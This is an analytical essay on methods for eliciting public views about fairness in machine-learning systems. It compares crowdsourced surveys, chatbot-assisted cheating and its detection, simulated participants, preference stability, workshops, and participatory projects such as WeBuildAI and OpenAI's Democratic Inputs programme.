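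Prolific's *Authenticity checks* (2026) reports that the company's chatbot check wrongly flags only 0.6% of honest answers. But the share of flags that are correct depends on how common cheating is. If 9% of participants use a chatbot and the check catches them all, about 94% of the flags will be correct. If only 1% do, about 63% will be correct, and a researcher who deletes every flagged response will lose more than one honest participant for every two cheaters.

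Most tasks that measure fairness judgements consist of clicks, so the chatbot check does not apply to them. Someone who asks a chatbot which hiring model is better and then clicks on its choice may leave no trace. But Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of the people they suspected of using AI got a simple multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answer that question correctly, and Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. A researcher who collects only clicks could therefore add one question asking for a written reason, both to learn the reason and to see who pastes an answer.

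Deleting everyone who pastes an answer may also remove people who hold the views they submit. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific members in which roughly a third said they had used AI to help with open questions, most commonly because they needed help expressing their thoughts. A person who has difficulty writing English may hold a firm view about a hiring model and have a chatbot phrase it. Removing such people would make the sample even more educated and fluent.

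Making it harder to cheat doesn't always help. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Politely asking people not to use AI may work better on a platform with more careful members. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people they asked on Prolific, though a drop from four to none could be chance.

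Detection also depends on keeping the tests secret. An expert who knew all the tests that Zhang and colleagues used built an agent that they never caught. The agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. This will deter cheating only as long as capable agents cost more to run than surveys pay.

### Replacing participants with simulated ones

Some researchers want to use language models as participants deliberately. They describe a person to a model and ask it how that person would answer. A simulated survey is cheap, and it could in principle include the judges and defendants who are hard to recruit on crowdsourcing platforms.

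*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of synthetic users to research in which models given people's demographic details reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys. The best evidence comes from a study cited in *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*, in which models matched individual participants' answers about as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The result is impressive, but people contradict themselves more often than one might expect, so matching their consistency is a lower standard than it may seem.

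Such accuracy usually requires a lot of information about real people. A "digital twin" is a simulation of one person, built from extensive data about them. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) cites a data set for building twins, which contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. The paper argues that richer descriptions still don't make the simulated individuals faithful. An employer who could get job applicants to answer 500 questions could ask them directly about the hiring models instead.

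High accuracy can also hide the people whose views matter most to a fairness study. If 80% of people prefer Model 1, a program that predicts Model 1 for everybody is right 80% of the time but wrong about everyone in the minority. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a comparison that found substantial differences between models' opinions and those of 60 American demographic groups. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

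*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that a twin's close resemblance to a person does not establish how many human answers it can replace in a valid study. To find out for a new question, such as a choice between two fairness metrics, a researcher has to ask real people and compare their answers with the twins' answers. Models can still save effort in smaller ways. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* uses simulated answers only to work out which questions to ask real people first.

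Even a perfect simulation would not satisfy people who want those affected to be involved because including them is right in itself. Simulating people does not give them a say, just as a court that simulated a defendant would not have heard from the defendant.

### Attention and honesty

Researchers try to keep out careless participants in three ways. An approval filter admits only people whose past work other researchers nearly always accepted. An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right. For example, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, and as a check included some patients whose lives the transplant would shorten. An exclusion rule determines whose answers to discard. Boerstler and colleagues dropped every answer from any session in which a participant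 failed a check.

The approval filter is the weakest of these. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's study had an approval rate above 98%, yet they flagged most of the Mechanical Turk workers. One reason may be that workers often had high rates only because nobody had checked their work. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) explains that the platform automatically approved any work that a researcher had neither accepted nor rejected within 30 days.

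Careless answers distort results most when a researcher is looking for a rare opinion. If 7% of people click at random on a yes-or-no question, 3.5% of the sample will appear to hold a view that perhaps nobody holds. The cluster of crowdworkers who seemed to favour less accurate hiring models was no larger than that.

Some bad answers come from people who are paying close attention. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people trade tips on getting into paid surveys and Facebook posts selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries with little English. Standard checks catch few such cases. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* found 1.4 fraudulent records for every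 valid one in a large survey of Californian families. Asking for both age and year of birth exposed one in five of the fraudulent records, and looking for repeated internet addresses one in ten. The two best methods together still missed about a quarter. Including the fake records would have made specialist care for children look easier to get than it was.

Platforms differ considerably in how carefully their members answer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* scored human respondents on seven kinds of behaviour. Respondents from companies that run their own panels did best, and those from marketplaces that pass on respondents from other suppliers did worse. This difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. The panels charged more, but cost less per usable answer. Prolific paid for the study and benefits from that conclusion, so independent confirmation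 would be useful.

### What pay does to the answers

Most platform studies pay a fixed sum per task, so people earn more per hour the faster they answer. The hiring study paid a flat $2.42, so someone who took the expected 20 minutes earned about $7 an hour, while someone who clicked through in five minutes earned about $29. In the survey that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, 40% of the Prolific members had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. They probably gave each one less thought than a new participant might.

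Approval filters also give workers a reason to submit the answer they think the researcher wants, because a rejected task lowers their approval rate and can shut them out of later studies. This could affect a fairness study more than most, because participants who are shown applicants' race can easily guess that the researcher hopes they will care about it.

Longer surveys with higher pay do not seem to make people cheat more. Xu and Malkin gave another group on Prolific a survey twice as long for twice the pay, and suspected 2% of using AI, compared with 8% for the short version. With 50 people in each group, the difference means little, but it doesn't support the idea that a ten-minute survey leads people to use chatbots.

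### Understanding the question

A careful participant can still misread a chart or a definition. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the display affects people's judgments of fairness. In the study, 80 Prolific members each considered ten facts that an algorithm might use, five for predicting reoffending and five for predicting whether a borrower would repay. For each fact, they said whether the algorithm should include it and how fair that would be.

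Half of the participants saw the data behind each fact as a scatterplot, and half saw a written summary. Within each half, some also saw how the cases had turned out, such as which borrowers had repaid. Two of the ten facts, a defendant's height and a borrower's weight, were deliberately absurd. Participants mostly rejected these, which suggests they were paying attention.

The display changed their answers, in opposite directions for different facts. In the paper's statistical model of the lending scenario, the odds of including a person's age were 0.44 times as high with text as with a scatterplot, while the odds of including the size of the loan were 2.2 times as high. If half of the people who saw the scatterplot would include each fact, about 31% of those who read the text would include age and about 68% the loan amount. An employer who asked the public which inputs to use could get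 a majority for or against the same fact by choosing how to display it.

The reversal for age is less secure than the rest. In the reoffending scenario, the same model implies almost no difference between text and scatterplot for age. The data set also had no ages for the borrowers, so the researchers made them up based on each borrower's income. This does not invalidate the comparison, since both groups saw the same ages, but nobody was judging a real relationship between age and repayment.

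The study cannot show whether the scatterplot or the text better captured people's opinions, because there is no correct opinion to compare the answers with. Some participants complained that they could not decipher the graphs, but that does not prove that the text gave their real opinion. The safest course is to present the same question in more than one format and doubt any preference that changes with the format. Yokota and Nakao used one table format throughout, so their results do not show how much the format affected the answers.

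Van Berkel and colleagues also asked two multiple-choice questions about the introduction. Fourteen people missed the one about how algorithms calculate risk, and thirteen missed the one about what a recidivist is, although the introduction had just defined the term. The researchers excluded only the five who missed both. Excluding everyone who missed either question would have removed 22 of the 80 and left a cleaner sample of people who read well. The more lenient rule kept 17 people who may not have known what they were judging.

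These questions tested the background, and a person could pass both without understanding a fairness metric. Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. Van Berkel and colleagues cite an experiment on a university admissions algorithm, in which showing people its inner workings improved their scores on a test of understanding but did not make them feel they understood it better. Simson and colleagues relied on such self-reports in their study of insurance models. A researcher could easily write a direct test by explaining equal selection rates, showing the ten job applicants, and asking which model achieves equal rates.

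### The same question on another day

Researchers who elicit moral preferences almost always ask only once, but Boerstler and colleagues questioned the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They ran two studies on Prolific, with 30 and 82 participants, who chose between the two kidney patients in each of 60 pairs per session. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order so that participants would not recognise them.

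Three of the six pairs were easy and three divided opinion. The table shows the second study, in which patients differed in traits such as expected years of life, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Stability is the share of times a person gave their own more common answer.

| Pair | Split between the two patients | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99% to 1% | 99.0% |
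| Easy 2 | 99.7% to 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% to 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Divided 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Divided 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Divided 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

People were almost perfectly consistent about the easy pairs, so they were evidently paying attention. On the pairs that divided opinion, they gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time, so most people did have a preference. But if a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two answers on different days will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%.

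Accidental clicks do not explain the unstable answers. In the second study, people had to confirm every choice in a separate window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers tended to be less stable when people responded more slowly and when they found the choice hard.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people and found that 6–20% of answers changed, depending on the pair. Their results come from 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, out of 1,410 who started. Most of the others passed the attention checks but did not come back often enough. Those who kept returning were probably more conscientious than average, so the general public's answers may change even more often.

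They also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models from different sessions agreed less as more time passed. Some people seemed to use fewer facts about the patients as the days went by, and others just varied. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a developer should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither when a person changes their mind. The later answer should count if the person has thought harder about dependents or been persuaded in a discussion, but not if they are tired of answering questions about kidney patients. The researcher has to ask why the answer changed, because the clicks alone don't show the reason.

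This instability is tolerable for an overall vote. If 70% of people really prefer Model 2 and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time, Model 2 will get 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14, or about 64% of the vote, which is still a majority. Estimates for individuals are affected much more. Keswani and colleagues found that the models' error rate was 5–16% higher for unstable people than for stable ones, even with 60 answers per session, three times as many as Yokota and Nakao had in total.

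Choosing between two hiring models that trade accuracy against equal selection rates is much more like the divided pairs than the easy ones. Repeating two or three of the 20 tables later in the same survey would have taken a minute and shown how consistently each crowdworker answered.

### When something depends on the answer

The 837 crowdworkers' choices did not lead to anyone losing a job. Peng and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether people vote differently when the result affects them. They planned to have 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers spend up to an hour transcribing lines of handwriting, then vote between pairs of schemes for dividing a bonus. The schemes would reward quantity and quality of work differently.

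Half of the workers would cast a hypothetical vote. For the other half, the researchers would pick one of the votes at random and carry it out, so none of them could gain by misstating a preference. Half of each group would also see the payouts under the schemes, such as the lowest, highest and average bonus. Pay stands in for a model's decisions, and equal pay for equal work, regardless of group, corresponds to equal opportunity.

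The researchers then planned to train a model on the workers who had not seen the amounts, so that it could predict real votes from hypothetical ones, and to test it on the workers who had. If it worked, a cheap hypothetical survey could replace a costly real one. The paper gives no results, and Google's page for Peng and colleagues lists only this plan.

If the two halves had voted differently, it would not have been obvious which half to believe. A fast typist who votes for payment per line may think it the fairest scheme or may just want the money, and the real vote gives that person more reason to think of the money. The real vote is a better guide to how people will react to a system once it affects them, though the hypothetical vote might be better for learning what they think is fair.

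There is some evidence that stakes affect fairness judgements. Van Berkel and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues, who told crowdworkers that an algorithm was deciding whether they would get a special qualification on their platform. The decisions were in fact random. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even if they had read that it was severely biased against some groups. A job applicant just rejected by Model 1 may likewise call it unfair for reasons that have little to do with selection rates.

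### What a workshop avoids

A workshop organiser who meets participants in person knows that the answers come from people. Rilla and colleagues rate live, supervised sessions, including those held over video, as the most reliable way to verify this, though they take far more staff time. Organisers lose some of this certainty when a group moves online and participants type their answers. Xu and Malkin cite a study whose researchers suspected about 21% of focus group participants of using a chatbot, based on how similar their texts were.

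A facilitator also notices when someone is lost and can explain the question again. People who are paid for five hours earn nothing extra by finishing early, so they have less reason to rush, though their minds can still wander while others talk.

Presentation effects are as much of a problem in a workshop as on a crowdsourcing platform, and they are harder to detect in a workshop because everyone in the room sees the same version of the question.

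Workshops do not show whether preferences are stable either, because most organisers meet their participants only once. A person who argues for Model 2 in a workshop may change their mind afterwards. Having argued for it in front of eight others could make them keep the view, but not because they had considered it more carefully.

The stakes are usually hypothetical in both workshops and crowdsourcing. An employer could make them real by promising a workshop, or a thousand applicants online, to adopt whichever model they choose. Participants would then have a reason to think harder, but also to exaggerate their preferences.

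## Ways of joining small groups with large online samples

A researcher can hold a workshop for tasks that require discussion and use a crowdsourcing platform for those that require many participants. Nakao had already combined the two in a project on loans before he and Yokota argued for crowdsourcing.

### A small group designs the tool and a crowd uses it

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, held online workshops with 12 people who had applied for a loan: three in the US, five in the UK and four in Japan. Each national group met twice for two hours, three weeks apart. At the first meeting they discussed four invented applications. A model had approved Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score who wanted a small loan for a used car. It had rejected Jennifer Clary, whose details were almost the same.

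The participants wanted to know which facts the model used, how much each counted, how certain its predictions were, and what had happened to similar applicants. Some feared that a postcode would mark a person as belonging to a certain community. The researchers turned these requests into a clickable draft and discussed it at the second meeting. They then built a working prototype in which people could mark decisions as fair or unfair and change the weight of each fact with a slider.

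Next, 388 Prolific members each spent 20 minutes using the prototype, which showed them a model's decisions on 300 real loan applications. The model treated foreign applicants worse than the bank had, approving them at 0.72 times the rate at which it approved citizens, compared with 0.85 times in the bank's records.

Of the 388 participants, 230 changed weights, on about four applications each. When the researchers pooled the changes, the disparate impact ratio rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the usual 0.8 threshold. But when they built a separate model from each person's changes, the ratio rose for 115 people and fell for the other 115. Like Taka and colleagues, the researchers did not compare the results with random changes, which might produce the same even split.

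The pooled result has another weakness. As the researchers describe the calculation, they applied the new weights only to the applications that participants had edited and kept the original weights for the rest. Two similar applicants could therefore be judged by different weights because a participant had edited one application and not the other.

Many participants were not looking for discrimination. When asked how they had judged fairness, 26% mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan and 16% mentioned equality of opportunity. About two thirds of the decisions they marked as unfair were approvals. They still objected to a larger share of the decisions about foreigners, which Nakao and colleagues take as a sign that participants had spotted the problem. However, participants who raised the ratio and those who lowered it gave nationality similar weights and differed on other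 facts, such as credit risk and the type of loan, so some of the improvement may have been accidental.

The large sample helped to check the design. In more than 75% of responses, people said there was nothing else they wanted to see or do, which suggests that the design suited more people than the 12 designers. But participants could use only the controls that the researchers had built, so someone who wanted the bank to use a different kind of rule had no slider for it.

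### What the loan study found about culture

Nakao and colleagues also looked for cultural differences, using the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's country scores on six dimensions. Participants from countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance, roughly how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity, marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 among those from low-scoring countries. Participants from countries that score low on indulgence, or how freely a society lets people enjoy life, also marked more decisions as unfair.

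The researchers then pooled the weight changes separately for the high and low group on each dimension. The pooled changes from each of the 12 groups raised the disparate impact ratio. The ratio fell just short of 0.8 for three groups and reached 0.888 for both the high uncertainty avoidance group and the low indulgence group.

This is weak evidence for the cultural explanation that Nakao and Yokota later gave. Everyone from the same country gets the same scores, so any other difference between, say, Portuguese and British members of Prolific, such as income or experience with banks, would look like an effect of culture. The groups also overlap, because the researchers divided the same 388 people in six ways.

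The crowd's geographic mix differed from that of the workshops. A third of the workshop participants were in Japan, but of the 388 crowd testers, 345 came from Europe, 11 from North America and only 2 from Asia. The crowd was therefore little help in checking whether the Japanese group's requests suited other people in Japan. The workshops revealed no cultural differences that affected the design, but with three to five people per country, they would have missed all but the most obvious ones.

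### Making the second stage compulsory

Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues (2021) turned this sequence into a general method called CoFAIR in *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency*. A small group of three to six people takes part in two or more workshops, which cover what the users need, what the design should contain, and whether a draft works. A broader evaluation always follows. Stumpf and colleagues warn that without it, a design that suits the small group may suit nobody else, just as an overfitted model matches its training data so closely that it fails on new cases.

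The loan project used CoFAIR twice, first in workshops with the public and then with six loan officers and six data scientists from Intesa Sanpaolo, the Italian bank that had supplied the loan records. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes the second round, which had two workshops two months apart. The broader evaluation that followed tested 17 employees of the same bank individually, all with at least a master's degree. This is a useful check, but the sample is no larger than some workshops. When the intended users are professionals at one company, a crowdsourcing platform cannot supply the large sample that the evaluation stage ideally needs.

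CoFAIR reduces the risk of relying on a small group, but even a small project can take several months. Stumpf and colleagues recommend separate workshops for groups with distinct backgrounds or tasks, which lets each group speak freely about its own needs. But it also meant that the loan officers never had to respond to applicants like those in the first round, so the method does not help settle disagreements between loan officers and applicants.

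A researcher can also ask people the same questions online and in person. In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues asked how a university should allocate 48 course places to 48 students who could not all have their first choice. Participants picked their favourite and least favourite of five algorithms. Some algorithms maximised total satisfaction, and others maximised the satisfaction of the least satisfied student. Some also favoured students with high grades.

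Seventy-two people answered the questions online. Another 34 answered them on paper in three focus groups and then discussed their answers. Participants picked algorithms that protected the least satisfied student in 77% of all choices. When the places were in medical specialisms instead of optional courses, many people gave more priority to students with high grades. The discussions showed why people disagreed but did not produce a consensus.

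Two of Webb and colleagues' focus groups had 14 and 16 members, well above the size at which Fay and colleagues found that the most talkative person had the most influence. Webb and colleagues collected written answers before each discussion, so that person could not affect the count of answers. They conclude that lay people can make informed choices between algorithms, but only about 20% of participants, or roughly 21 people, came from non-technical backgrounds.

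### Models that vote for the people who trained them

Another approach gives each person a model that votes for them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed it in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

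The year-long food-donation project that Nakao and Yokota cite as an example of the workshop approach included only one workshop, in which five people met for an hour. By the paper's account, participants spent roughly 70 hours working individually with researchers, compared with five person-hours in the workshop. The project's small size is therefore little evidence of how many people a workshop can include.

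The project began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. All but one of the people involved were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to recruiting volunteers from a largely white population of charity staff and helpers. The people who eat the donated food did not take part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

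#### Learning one person's model

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. For each one, a website generated two hypothetical recipients, and the participant chose which should get a donation. The website listed facts about each recipient, such as travel time, the number of people it served, the local poverty rate, and how long ago it had last received food.

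The researchers then estimated each person's weights by finding the ones that best explained that person's choices, much as Yokota and Nakao did in the hiring study. For example, someone who kept choosing distant recipients in poor areas over nearby ones in richer areas would get a high weight for poverty compared with travel time.

Participants could then write their own scoring rules, such as a number of points for each level of poverty. Writing the rules changed some participants' minds. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. Afterwards, thirteen people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their models.

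In the third session, the researchers showed participants both models without saying which was which, along with the cases in which the two disagreed. Of the 15 people who reached this session, ten chose the model learned from their comparisons and five chose their own rules. *WeBuildAI* gives accuracy figures for 14 of them. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched participants' answers 83% of the time on average, and the written rules 78%. For one volunteer, the learned model matched only 56% of her answers, while her written rules matched 80%.

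The 837 crowdworkers in the hiring study had no chance to see their estimated weights and reject them. A platform could offer this, since a computer can draw the charts and pick out the disputed cases. Even with that chance, one member of the charity's staff gave different answers depending on how she was asked. She favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules and short journeys when she compared pairs. She kept the model based on her comparisons because it was more realistic, though a charity that wants to change its habits might prefer the one based on her rules.

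#### Combining the models

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* options, a voter gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k*, so with three options the points are 2, 1 and 0. In Lee and colleagues' example, voter 1 ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and voter 2 ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*.

| Option | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Total |
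|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Options *a* and *b* are each ranked first by one voter, but *b* wins because voter 1 ranks it second while voter 2 ranks *a* last. The rule favours options that many people find acceptable. But like averaging, it combines everyone's preferences into a total, so a small group with unusual views can lose repeatedly.

The result also depends on how much each vote counts. If voter 1's ballot counted three times, *a* would win by 6 points to 5. All but one participant thought the four stakeholder groups should have unequal influence, and the researchers used the average of the shares the participants proposed. The last column below shows each group's share divided equally among its members.

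| Group | Began | Finished every individual session | Share of votes | Share per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 5 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 5 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 2 | 11% | 1.8% |

Each staff member therefore had about five times as much influence as someone from a recipient organisation. Participants justified this by saying that staff knew the whole operation. The weighting also left almost half the power with the people who already made the decisions. The final algorithm used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who left early and never checked whether their models represented them.

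Lee and colleagues think that participants could hardly gain by answering dishonestly, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. They may underestimate the opportunity. In the example, voter 1 could turn a defeat into a three-way tie by falsely ranking *b* last. A small food pantry could also help itself every time, without predicting any particular donation, by giving a high weight to being small.

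The approach lets people influence thousands of decisions without meeting. They can also learn from each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but learned from the volunteers' models that some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

Researchers would still have to help people one at a time, and four hours of individual sessions for each of 837 people would take them more than 3,300 hours. The comparisons can run online without a researcher, as the 13 people who updated their models showed, but the explanations and interviews would be harder to replace.

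### Teaching first, then negotiating

*EARN Fairness*, described earlier, also starts with individual sessions, but it adds a real negotiation. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Luo and colleagues asked people which metrics they preferred and how close to equal treatment a model must come to count as fair, since choosing a metric does not set that threshold.

Luo and colleagues argue for teaching people the metrics directly because, when researchers infer a preference from someone's choice of model, the person never sees the metric and may not hold the view the choice implies. This argument applies to several of the crowdsourcing studies, and it is partly a criticism of a method that Nakao, one of Luo's co-authors, used in the hiring study. The uncertain weights in that study suggest that the criticism is fair.

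Teaching participants makes their answers much easier to interpret, and negotiation can produce new ideas, such as the appeals procedure. But all 18 participants were potential credit applicants, so the study shows how applicants negotiate with each other, not how they would negotiate with a bank. Putting 837 people into teams of six would also take about 140 sessions.

A researcher could scale up only one of the two steps, by having hundreds of people learn the metrics online and rank them, then inviting a few teams of people who disagree. The large sample would show how common each view was, and the teams could look for proposals missing from the original list. The large sample could then vote on those proposals. The researcher would still have to decide which disagreements were worth a team's time.

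### Discussion among hundreds of people online

AI companies have tried to include more people in discussions. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme to test ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Each experiment had to include at least 500 people. In its call for proposals, OpenAI admitted that online methods might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person, but it asked for methods that could expand to include more people. Nakao and Yokota rely on the same premise about scale without stating it.

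Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the call and the ten teams' reports and heard from six of the teams. Most projects were variations on Pol.is, a website where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. A program then searches for statements that many people support. Several teams added a chatbot to do some of a facilitator's work. In one project, participants typed advice for a woman deciding whether to end a pregnancy. The chatbot summarised the value it inferred from each person's advice and asked for a personal story to illustrate it. The team turned these answers into "value cards" for other participants to vote on.

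A chatbot can hold 500 conversations at once and ask each person for reasons, which neither a single facilitator nor tick-boxes can do. But it may put off the people whose objections matter most. The Inclusive AI team worked with people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South, and found that satisfaction differed between participants who trusted AI and those who did not. Moats and Ganguly suggest that sceptics may need a human moderator. Another team, led by the news organisation Rappler, used AI moderators online and human moderators in person.

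Inclusive AI also tested different voting methods. One was quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel by casting several votes on the same issue. Casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² credits, so someone with 16 credits can cast four votes on one issue or one vote on each of 16. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* describes an experiment with the same two groups on gender bias in AI-generated images. Participants felt that their contributions were meaningful, particularly under quadratic voting when everyone had equal power, though people can be satisfied with a vote even if it changes nothing.

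Other exercises used simpler questions. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project, a civic group, asked the public in June 2023 which AI risks developers should put first. Participants compared pairs of statements and could add their own concerns for others to judge. This partly solves the problem of missing options, but concerns added on the last day will get few votes.

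The same group worked with Anthropic on the exercise in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on an online forum, describes the participants as crowdworkers and argues that the exercise was based on the same assumptions as OpenAI's programme.

### The case against one large exercise

Moats and Ganguly identify six such assumptions:

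- Participation must be able to grow.
- It should concern a single general-purpose model.
- One form of participation will suit everyone.
- The aim is to extract abstract principles.
- People should reach a consensus on those principles.
- The participants should be representative of the public.

They argue that organisers can involve many people and still treat them with care, and that small meetings can be callous. They also argue that no form of participation is neutral. For example, British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s demanded certain kinds of evidence, which sidelined activists who wanted to object on economic grounds.

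Their preferred alternative is to start with a specific use. The Ubuntu-AI team worked with artists in Africa to design an image generator that could trace each image back to the artists whose work had shaped it, so that they could be credited or paid. The team also proposed that many local discussions, each run in a way that suits its community, feed into a central one. This would join small groups with large numbers of people more thoroughly than a workshop followed by a survey. Someone would still need to choose a rule for combining the local results, and that choice could matter as much as it did at the food charity.

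The assumption about consensus is the most damaging for decisions about fairness. If an organiser asked about the ten job applicants, nearly all participants would agree that "the employer should treat applicants with respect", but they would be divided on whether the employer should give up ten points of accuracy for equal selection rates. A procedure that keeps only popular statements would discard the one about accuracy, although only that statement helps to choose between Model 1 and Model 2.

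Moats and Ganguly offer less evidence on whether their alternative works better. They examined the assumptions in the ten reports and did not compare the results of large and small exercises. They also acknowledge that the programme was a pilot run by a company that needs to make a profit. And they give little credit to representative samples for guarding against self-selection. If a company lets people decide for themselves whether to take part, it may hear mostly from enthusiasts.

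### Whether the results reached a working system

The designs differ less in what happened to their results than in how they collected them.

| Project | How far the result got |
|---|---|
| Loan prototype (Nakao and colleagues) | Researchers applied the changes to old loan applications |
| Bank staff (CoFAIR) | 17 employees tested a prototype |
| Food donations (WeBuildAI) | Researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations |
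| Credit rating (EARN Fairness) | Three teams chose metrics for a study scenario |
| Democratic Inputs | Ten teams reported to OpenAI |
| Public rules (Anthropic) | Participants produced rules meant to influence a chatbot |

The food project has the best evidence that participation could improve real decisions. Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on five months of past donations and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

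| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so a more equal distribution alone does not prove that the participants' judgements were useful. Reaching poorer areas with shorter journeys is more impressive. However, the simulation included only some of the limits dispatchers faced. It checked opening hours and types of food, but food pantries in it could not refuse a delivery when their fridges were full.

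The researchers connected the tool to the charity's existing software and said their next step was a field trial. In daily use, the tool would have shown a dispatcher the 12 highest-scoring organisations and let the dispatcher choose. Almost all participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher may know things that are missing from the data. One staff member said she might use the stakeholders' rankings to break a tie between similar organisations. If every dispatcher did that, the voting rule, which took a year of work, would affect only choices between organisations that the dispatcher considered about equal.

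Lee and colleagues distinguish between indirect participation, in which designers listen to people and then decide, and direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm. OpenAI's programme was indirect. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* calls the teams' role "purely advisory" and compares the programme to market research. In the June 2023 survey, OpenAI was a "committed audience", meaning that it promised to listen. By April 2024 the company had a team working on ways for the public to steer its models, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). A permanent team makes further consultation more likely, but it does not oblige the company to follow the results.

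*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes milestones that organisations and outsiders can use to judge how democratic decisions about AI are. An employer could apply the same idea on a small scale by announcing, before a vote, which decisions it will settle and on what grounds managers may overrule it, and later publishing how often they did.
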